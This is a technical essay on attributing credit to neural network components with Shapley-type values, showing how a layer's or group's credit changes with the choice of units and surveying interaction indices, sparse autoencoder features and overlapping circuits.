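The price is efficiency, since the credits add up to 5/4 in one network and 3/4 in the other, although both networks have a performance of 1. An argument that Casajus uses shows that 2-efficiency alone can force a wrong total. Let a1, a2 and b have credits x, y and z in the both-units network. If b merges into a1, that player has x + z. If b merges into a2 instead, that player has y + z. Both mergers lead to the same game between a1 and a2, in which both are necessary. If these two players merge as well, the one remaining player produces everything and must get 1, so

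x + y + 2z = 1.

The same argument with a2 or a1 in b's place gives x + 2y + z = 1 and 2x + y + z = 1. The only solution is x = y = z = 1/4, for a total of 3/4. Casajus proves in general that the Banzhaf value is the only 2-efficient rule that credits a player who always adds the same amount with exactly that amount. He doesn't need to assume symmetry, because 2-efficiency implies it.

Even this neutrality stops at pairs. Suppose layer A has three units and the network needs all of them and b. Each unit makes a difference in one case out of eight, so the units of A have a total of 3/8, while A as one player has 1/2. The total is also 3/8 if any one unit of A is enough. It may seem that one could merge a1 with a2, then merge the result with a3, and lose nothing at either step. Each merger does preserve the total of the two players who merge, but it also changes the credit of everyone else:

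| Players in the network that needs all four units | Credit of each player | Total for layer A |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, b | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| {a1, a2}, a3, b | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {a1, a2, a3}, b | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When a1 and a2 merge, a3's credit doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, although a3 takes no part in the merger. In general, the Banzhaf value gives d(T)/2^(|T|−1) to each member of a set T. If k members of T merge, their combined credit changes from k times that amount to 2^(k−1) times that amount, and the two are equal only when k is 1 or 2.

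A whole layer's Banzhaf value can be far larger or far smaller than the sum of its units' values. Suppose layer A has 100 units and the network needs both b and at least r of those units. Treated as one player, A has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 for every r. If r is 1 or 100, the units' values add up to 100/2^100, which is almost zero. If r is 50, they add up to about 4, which is four times the performance of the whole network.

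The Banzhaf value also depends almost entirely on heavily damaged networks, because a typical set has about half of the players off. In a game with 64 modules, like Zhang and colleagues' game on Mixtral, only about one set in 27 trillion has four or fewer modules off. If a model with many modules missing performs at chance, as they argue, nearly every marginal contribution that the Banzhaf value averages is zero.

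### Giving up symmetry: one fixed order

An analyst can keep efficiency by restoring the parts in one fixed order and crediting each part with the change in performance when it is restored. The credits add up to the performance of the whole network because each intermediate worth is added once and subtracted once. For the same reason, if the members of a group are adjacent in the order, as in the orders behind the Owen value, their credits add up to what the group would get as a single player in the same place. Null players get nothing, and the method needs only one measurement per part.

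However, the credit depends on the order. With the order a1, a2, b, unit b gets all the credit in both example networks, and layer A gets 0. With the order b, a1, a2, layer A gets 1 and b gets 0. The choice of network affects only how credit is divided inside A. In the second order, a1 gets the credit in the either-unit network and a2 gets it in the both-units network.

If the members of a group aren't adjacent in the order, the credits aren't the same at every grain. In the order a1, b, a2, the units of A together get 0 in the either-unit network and 1 in the both-units network. As one player, A has to come either before b, where it gets 0 even in the both-units network, or after b, where it gets 1 even in the either-unit network.

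The layers of a language model have a natural order, but one could restore them from either end. Suppose that, on some task, removing any one of three cornerstone modules near the input of the smaller Llama 3 model reduces accuracy to chance, and removing more modules doesn't repair the damage. If the analyst starts at the output end, accuracy stays at chance until the last cornerstone is restored. This is the first attention module, which gets all the credit. If the analyst starts at the input end, the cornerstones return first and get credit only for what the first two layers can do without the other thirty, which is probably very little.

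Averaging over all orders removes this arbitrariness and gives the Shapley value. But credit then depends on the grain again, because the members of any given group are not consecutive in most orders. The Shapley value satisfies a weaker kind of consistency under mergers, and *Consecutive amalgamations and an axiomatization of the Shapley value* (1995) uses this, together with the standard division for two players, to characterise it.

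*Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) shows that no rule satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom and *collusion neutrality* together, even without symmetry. Collusion neutrality is a related condition under which two players who start to act together keep the same total credit. All three conditions can hold if the players are nodes of a network without cycles and only connected sets can cooperate. One such rule picks a node as the root and gives each node the worth of the branch that starts there, minus the worths of the smaller branches that start at its neighbours further from the root. The simplest case is a chain with the root at one end, where the rule gives the credits from restoring the nodes one by one in a fixed order, starting at the other end.

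Layers without skip connections form such a chain, but their neurons don't, because two neurons in one layer that both connect to the same two neurons in the next make a cycle. Skip connections also create cycles among the layers. A lesion experiment can also keep any set of parts intact, connected or not, so leaving out the disconnected sets would be the analyst's decision.

Path methods scale parts down gradually instead of switching them off. If all the parts follow the same path, a group's credit equals the sum of its parts' credits.

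### Counting a group by its size

Giving the merged player double weight is the obvious way to stop layer A from losing credit when it merges in the both-units network. In *On Weighted Shapley Values*, Kalai and Samet (1987) study rules that divide each dividend in proportion to the players' weights, an idea that goes back to Shapley. They propose size as a suitable weight in some cases where the players are groups of individuals. With size as the weight, layer A gets 2/3 in both example networks, as it does under Levy and McLean's size-weighted rule. This matches its summed credit only in the both-units network.

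The mismatch in the either-unit network grows with the size of the layer. If A has 100 units and any one of them is enough, the size weight gives the layer a credit of 100/101, which is 100 times the total credit of its units.

Kalai and Samet distinguish two kinds of group, each with its own family of weighted rules. In a group of *partners*, an incomplete set of members achieves nothing, as with a1 and a2 in the both-units network. In a group of *representatives*, any single member achieves as much as all of them, as with a1 and a2 in the either-unit network. The family for partners is equivalent to averaging over random orders in which heavier players tend to come later. If A has weight 2 and b has weight 1, A comes after b two times in three. Both are necessary in the merged game, so whichever comes last gets the credit, and A gets 2/3 on average. The family for representatives reverses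 these orders, so A comes last one time in three and gets 1/3, which is the summed credit in the either-unit network.

An analyst who knows which kind of group a layer is can therefore choose the family that matches. Most layers will be neither. Suppose the network needs b and at least r of A's n units, so that their summed credit is r/(n + 1). If b has weight 1, the partners' rule gives the merged layer this amount only if the layer's weight is

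r/(n + 1 − r).

For a layer of 99 units, the correct weight is 1/99 if one unit is enough, 1 if 50 are needed, and 99 if all 99 are needed. The weight depends on r, the number of units needed, as well as on the size of the layer. The merged game contains no information about r.

Weighting by size also counts units that do nothing. If only two of a layer's 100 neurons work, and the network needs both of them and b, the neurons' summed credit is 2/3, but the size weight gives the layer 100/101. Adding more dead neurons raises the layer's share. Vidal-Puga's size-based bargaining rule has the same drawback.

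Finding the correct weight for a layer requires experiments with only part of the layer switched off. *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value and the Harsanyi set* (Besner, 2018) uses conditions on splitting or merging players to characterise weighted rules whose weights can depend on the game. If a layer's weight depends on how its units work together, the analyst must measure the finer game before calculating credits in the coarser one. The two grains would then agree, but the analyst would lose the saving in computation that makes coarse games attractive.

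### Rules that ignore what the parts do

Players can also form a partnership without merging into one player. *Forming and dissolving partnerships in cooperative game situations* (Platz and Østerdal, 2010) studies groups whose members commit to work with outsiders only when all of them take part. In a lesion experiment, lesioning any member would disable the whole group, although each member could still be lesioned separately. If a1 and a2 form such a partnership in the either-unit network, neither can work with b without the other, so the network becomes the both-units network. Their total Shapley credit rises from 1/3 to 2/3, whereas merging would raise it only to 1/2.

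Platz and Østerdal ask which rules never reward players for forming or dissolving a partnership. They prove that equal division is the only such rule that gives equal credit to players with equal effects.

1. Everyone except L forms a partnership. The group's total doesn't change, so L keeps its credit. The partners now have equal effects and get equal credit, which is above the average for all players.
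2. Everyone except H forms a partnership. H keeps its above-average credit, and the others, including L, now share equally and are below the average.
3. Everyone except L forms a partnership again, and L keeps its below-average credit. But by now no set short of the full one is worth anything, so all the players have equal effects and must get the average.

Equal division gives a dead unit as much credit as any other. Platz and Østerdal show that no rule with equal treatment can give null players nothing and also resist both kinds of manipulation. A rule can still resist one kind on some classes of games. On convex games whose worths are never negative, forming a partnership never lowers the members' total Shapley credit. Dividing the total equally among the non-null players has the same property on all monotonic games.

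Equal division still depends on the grain, because merging players changes how many there are. Layer A gets 2/3 of the total when its two units are separate players and 1/2 when they are merged. Van den Brink shows that a linear rule satisfies both efficiency and collusion neutrality exactly when it divides the total in proportion to weights set in advance. Such a rule gives the same credit at every grain if a merged player's weight is the sum of its members' weights.

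For example, an analyst could give each part credit in proportion to its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A layer with 30% of the parameters would get 30% of the performance, and the credits of its heads or neurons would add up to that 30% however they were grouped. The analyst would measure only the performance of the intact network, without removing any parts, so a layer whose removal did no harm would get the same credit as an equally large layer whose removal broke the network.

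## How should the units be chosen if the credit depends on them?

Every efficient rule that doesn't depend on the players' names gives some group different credit when the network is divided more or less finely, so an analyst has to justify the choice of units. People who use Shapley credit could see this dependence as harmless, a defect, or useful information about the network.

### Harmless, a defect or a measurement

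The dependence is harmless if credits for different units are used to answer different questions. Deleting one of a layer's interchangeable experts loses little, but deleting the whole layer loses a lot, and someone considering either deletion needs the credit for that unit. Making the two credits agree would help with neither decision. *Agents that Matter* similarly treats the set of coalitions to average over, for teams of AI agents, as a design choice and not as a fixed part of the method.

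This works well when the analyst has a particular intervention in mind, but less well for a general claim that a layer is important. Someone who asks how much layer 5 matters rarely has a view on whether the heads of layer 9 should be separate players, even though layer 5's credit depends on that choice.

One can argue that this dependence on units is a defect, because credit should belong to the mechanism and not to its description. Someone could make a layer of interchangeable units look minor by listing its units separately, without changing any weights. The mass of an engine part doesn't depend on the parts list, and on this view its contribution shouldn't either.

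But contribution is quite different from mass. The mechanism determines how well the network performs with any given set of parts intact, however those parts are grouped into units. It doesn't determine how to divide the credit for a result that several parts produce only together. In the both-units network, the weights give no reason to prefer giving layer A two thirds of the credit over giving it half. The complaint would be stronger if networks had natural units, because the credits of those units would then take priority over all others.

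An analyst can also measure the *gap*, which is a group's credit as a single unit minus the sum of its members' separate credits. As derived earlier, the gap is a weighted sum of the dividends that two or more members share with outsiders, so a nonzero gap shows that the group interacts with the rest of the network.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, similarly argue that when the credit for a group of input variables, such as words, conflicts with the credits of its members, researchers should explain the conflict instead of forcing the credits to agree. Their score for a group S adds up |S|/|T| of every interaction T that contains all of S. The conflict is then the part of the members' credits that comes from interactions containing some but not all of the members.

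This score differs from group credit, and is better suited to testing whether a group's members always act together than to measuring what the group contributes. If we use the dividends as the interactions, layer A scores 2/3 in the both-units network, with no conflict, because its units always act together. In the either-unit network, it scores −2/3 with a conflict of 1, although the network can't work without the layer. Zheng and colleagues also allow OR interactions, which would change these numbers.

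### Estimating the gap

An analyst can estimate both credits from the same random orders:

1. Draw a random order of all the units and restore them one at a time. Add up the changes in performance when members of the group return. This is one sample of the summed credit.
2. Pick one member at random and keep only the outsiders that came before it in the order. Measure performance with these outsiders alone, then with the whole group restored as well. The difference is one sample of the group credit.
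3. Subtract the first sample from the second. Repeat for many orders and average the results.

The second step works because the outsiders that come before a randomly chosen member have the same distribution as those that come before a merged player. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of orders.

Using the same order for both samples removes much of the noise. In the either-unit network, the difference for layer A is 1 in a sixth of the draws and 0 otherwise. The gap of 1/6 reaches twice its standard error after about 20 orders, compared with 68 if the analyst estimates the two credits from separate runs. For Mixtral's 256 experts, each order takes 256 measurements, and the extra step adds two for each of the 32 layers. With the extra step, the nine-day computation by Dixit and colleagues would have taken about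 eleven days.

Shapley credits can contain errors even when the analyst doesn't sample orders. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) computes credits for three modules of an AI agent from all eight combinations instead of sampling orders, but each worth is an average over only six random seeds, so the credits are still uncertain. An analyst who measures accuracy on 30 questions has the same problem, and should also check how much the gap changes with a different sample of questions. Testing many groups adds false alarms. If none of 32 layers had a true gap, one or two would probably still show a gap larger than twice the standard error.

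*Verify Claims, Not Scores* also reports interactions separately from the credits, because each Shapley credit already includes the module's share of the interactions. A gap should likewise be reported beside the credits, not counted as an extra part of the total.

### What a large or small gap says about a grouping

Suppose a network does two tasks, and its performance is the number of tasks it can do. One task requires x1, x2 and c, and the other requires y1, y2 and c. The only nonzero dividends are 1 for {x1, x2, c} and 1 for {y1, y2, c}. If the analyst groups x1 with x2, the gap between the group's credit and the sum of its members' separate credits is −1/6, because x1 and x2 both need c. Either adding c to the group or splitting the group brings the gap to zero.

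A small gap is weaker evidence. The group {x1, y1} has a gap of zero because no dividend contains both units, yet neither unit can do anything without others. An extra check that takes little compute is to measure the group alone and the outsiders alone, and subtract both from the performance of the whole network. The result is the sum of all dividends that include units from both inside and outside the group. It is 2 for {x1, y1} and 1 for {x1, x2, c}, whose only link to the outside is c's role in the other task. Positive and negative dividends can still cancel in this sum.

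Choosing the grouping with the smallest gaps would lead to one of two extremes, single units or the whole network as one group, because both have gaps of zero. The analyst therefore has to set the number of groups on other grounds, such as the available computing time or the number of parts that someone can remove. Sometimes no grouping in between works. In the both-units network, for example, every pair has a gap of −1/6. The analyst can then report both credits and say that the units can't be separated from the rest.

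### Pairwise interactions as a guide

When a gap is large, the analyst needs to know which outsiders cause it. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed an index that measures how strongly two players interact:

I(i, j) = Σ over S of [s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of other players, and s is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the interaction of i and j when the players in S are intact. The weight on each S is the probability of drawing it by choosing a size at random and then a random set of that size. Each set T that contains both players adds d(T)/(|T| − 1) to the index, where d(T) is the dividend of T.

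In the either-unit network, the index is −1/2 for the pair a1 and a2, which duplicate each other, and 1/2 for the pair a1 and b. In the both-units network, it is 1/2 for every pair. In the network with two tasks, it is 1/2 for the pair x1 and c, and 0 for the pair x1 and y1. Going by the index, c should be added to the group {x1, x2}, which is correct.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Technical Note* that the index equals the credit of the merged pair minus the credits the two members would each have if the other were permanently off. The gap instead subtracts the credits they have when both take part, so the two measures can disagree. For a network of only two perfect duplicates, the index is −1 and the gap is 0.

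They also split the index by context. Let I_m be the average interaction of i and j when exactly m other players are intact. The index is the plain average of these values over m from 0 to n − 2. Weighting them by the random restoration moments described earlier gives the exact gap for the pair:

gap = the sum over m of I_m × (n − 2 − 2m) / (n(n − 1)).

The weights are positive when few other units are intact and negative when many are. For a1 and a2 in the either-unit network, I_0 is 0 and I_1 is −1, so the gap is (−1) × (−1/6) = 1/6. An analyst who has measured pairwise interactions at several levels of damage can therefore predict which pairs would gain credit if merged.

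Two units can interact and still have an index near zero, because their interactions in different contexts can cancel. Pairwise indices aren't enough for larger groups, and *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives the rule for extending them. The interaction of a set is the interaction of all but one of its members when that member is present, minus their interaction when it is absent. For three players, the index is an average of Segal's third difference, which determines whether merging two of them is profitable.

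*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) compares the credit a group gets as a single player with the credits its members get individually, and uses these comparisons to build trees of interactions for language models. The best way to group network parts depends on the purpose. Someone deleting parts should group units with strongly negative interaction indices, since duplicates can each have low credit and the whole set might otherwise be removed. Grouping units with strongly positive indices is more useful for finding parts that carry out a task together.

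The number of pairs is the main obstacle. Mixtral's experts form 32,640 pairs, and the filters that Ghorbani and Zou scored in Inception-v3 form 148 million. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, find strong interactions without testing each pair. They switch off random sets of parts, fit decision trees to the results and read the strongest interactions from the trees. They applied this to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measuring accuracy on school-level US history questions. Using interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than scoring heads one at a time or taking the best of 5,000 random selections.

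The fitted trees also suggest that late layers are more reasonable units than early ones. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a much larger share of the effect in layers 30 to 32 than in layers 1 to 3. However, Butler and colleagues analysed three layers at a time, so their results don't cover interactions between distant layers, such as those between the early cornerstone modules and the rest of the model.

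In principle, one fitted model of this kind could supply credits for every possible grouping without new measurements, because it predicts the performance of any set of parts. But group credit depends on sets made up of whole groups, and the predictions would be least reliable for these sets because random samples rarely include them. For example, a random set of Mixtral's experts contains all or none of the eight experts in a given layer only once in 128 draws, so an analyst would have to add lesions of complete layers to the training data.

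### Does a network have natural units?

Neurons are the obvious units because the architecture defines them, but Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an explanation in terms of the wrong units can be accurate without being meaningful to people. Language models represent more concepts than their layers have dimensions, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, which makes its credit hard to interpret. In the digit classifiers of Dixit and colleagues, a penalty on absolute weights produced a few neurons that were important for several digits. Without a penalty, some neurons helped with certain digits and harmed others, and these effects can cancel in a neuron's credit for overall accuracy.

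Researchers also hoped that attention heads would be natural units, but found that heads respond to unrelated concepts too. Many therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, which ideally stands for one concept. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the size of the dictionary, but a natural set of units shouldn't depend on that choice.

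Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units don't divide further. Features were already known to split as the dictionary grows. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If splitting were the only difference between small and large dictionaries, each feature in a small dictionary would be a group of finer features from a large one.

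Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2-small and moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer's activity, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the autoencoder half its size. Other features overlapped with several features of the smaller autoencoder, which suggests that they combine those features.

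To test whether large dictionaries contain indivisible features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with E. Given only descriptions of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the components don't fully account for the features. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and don't rule out that canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

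Zhang and Wang propose five criteria for good units instead: no duplicates, no missing concepts, one concept per feature, no unused features, and few active features on any input. They found that the dominant features, those that account for the most activity, are less interpretable and more redundant than others. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of features, the ten that are active most often make up 7.8% of the activity on an input. Duplicates among the dominant features would share Shapley credit, as a1 and a2 do in the either-unit network. Applying the criteria also requires a list of concepts at a stated level of detail, so the grain must still be chosen, but for the concepts rather than the network.

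Autoencoder features don't reproduce a layer's activity exactly, so in a lesion experiment their credits add up to the performance of an approximate network. In the GPT-2-small experiments, replacing the activity with 768 features recovered 91.5% of the prediction quality lost by zeroing the layer, and 49,152 features recovered 97.8%. The credits from two dictionaries therefore add up to different totals unless the analyst adds the unexplained activity as another player.

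Methods that decompose a network's parameters avoid this mismatch. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for simple components in the weights by perturbing the components and measuring how the output responds. The components add up to the original parameters, so leaving them all intact gives the original network. Only a few of them should matter on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach from mostly small test models to a whole language model, and tests the components against deliberately damaging combinations of lesions as well as random ones.

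Of the ways to find units, this one matches a lesion game most closely. If it works perfectly, removing any combination of the unimportant components on a given input has no effect, as long as the important ones stay intact. The unimportant components may still not be null players, because one could act as a backup when an important component is off. The method also selects for components that are simple and rarely needed. These components are better evidence of natural units than neurons are, but they don't prove that a network has only one natural division, because a different definition of simplicity could produce other units.

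### Groups found from the credits themselves

Dixit and colleagues grouped filters by what they contribute instead of looking for natural units. They trained a network with 1,987 filters to generate pictures of faces, then computed each filter's Shapley credit for every pixel of 32 generated faces, which gave them a map of each filter's contributions. They calculated the absolute correlation between every pair of maps and divided the filters into clusters with an algorithm that finds densely connected communities. They compared all the filters at once, so a cluster could include filters from different layers.

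Switching off one whole cluster turned brown-haired faces blond, and switching off another turned blond faces brown-haired. Removing a cluster for teeth changed open smiles into closed-lip smiles. Removing the clusters for eyes and teeth together also closed the lips, but left a dark, unrealistic shape around the eyes.

These lesions show that credits can help find groups with a specific, recognisable function, which a division into layers might not reveal. They don't show that the clusters are independent units, because filters can have similar credit maps whether they duplicate one another, depend on one another or act separately on the same pixels. Units a1 and a2 have identical credits in both example networks, so a method that compares credits would group them in both. Because the clustering ignores the sign, it can also join two filters with opposite effects.

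The hair results suggest interactions between clusters. When the brown-hair cluster is off, blond hair appears, perhaps because other filters take over. Dixit and colleagues think that the network can easily replace a simple feature such as hair colour, but has no substitute for eyes. The gap between a cluster's group credit and the summed credits of its filters would be a good test for interactions. Because the credits are maps, the gap would also be a map, showing in which parts of the face the cluster's filters interact with filters outside it. Dixit and colleagues did not compare these two credits, and they left the analysis of pairwise interactions to future work.

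### Units that overlap

Owen values require a partition of the units, but circuits often share units, so the analyst has to decide which group a shared unit belongs to. In the network with two tasks, the circuits {x1, x2, c} and {y1, y2, c} share c, have the same structure and are equally valuable.

| Partition | x1 and x2, each | c | y1 and y2, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley credit) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
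| {x1, x2, c} and {y1, y2} | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| {x1, x2} and {y1, y2, c} | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| {x1, x2}, {c} and {y1, y2} | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

Assigning c to one circuit gives that circuit's other units more credit than their counterparts. Making c its own group restores the symmetry, but c then gets half of all the credit.

An analyst can compute the gap without partitioning the units, by merging one group at a time. Each of the two complete circuits in this network has a group credit of 4/3, equal to its summed credit, so both pass the test. The two group credits add up to 8/3, more than the total performance of 2, because both circuits include the shared unit. An analyst can report credits for overlapping circuits as long as nobody treats them as shares of one total.

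Another option is the Myerson value, which *Agents that Matter* compares with the Shapley and Owen values. The analyst supplies a graph of connections between players instead of a partition, and the value of a set of players is the sum of the values of its connected pieces. This suits agents that exchange messages only with certain others. In a language model with skip connections, each layer's output reaches all later layers, so the full graph would split very few sets into separate pieces. If the analyst included only the connections in known circuits, the credits would depend on that choice, just as Owen values depend on the partition.

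Features from dictionaries of different sizes are harder to compare because they overlap. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with nine features such as "blue square". Suppose the nine kinds of object are equally common, and the model gets an object right only if all the features that describe it are switched on. In the small dictionary, each object needs both its colour and its shape, so each of the six features gets a credit of 1/6. In the large one, each of the nine features gets 1/9, so the three blue features together get 1/3. Switching off "blue" in the small dictionary makes the model get the same objects wrong as switching off the three blue features in the large one, but "blue" gets twice as much credit in the large dictionary. Regrouping the features can't fix this, because "blue square" belongs equally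 to "blue" and to "square".
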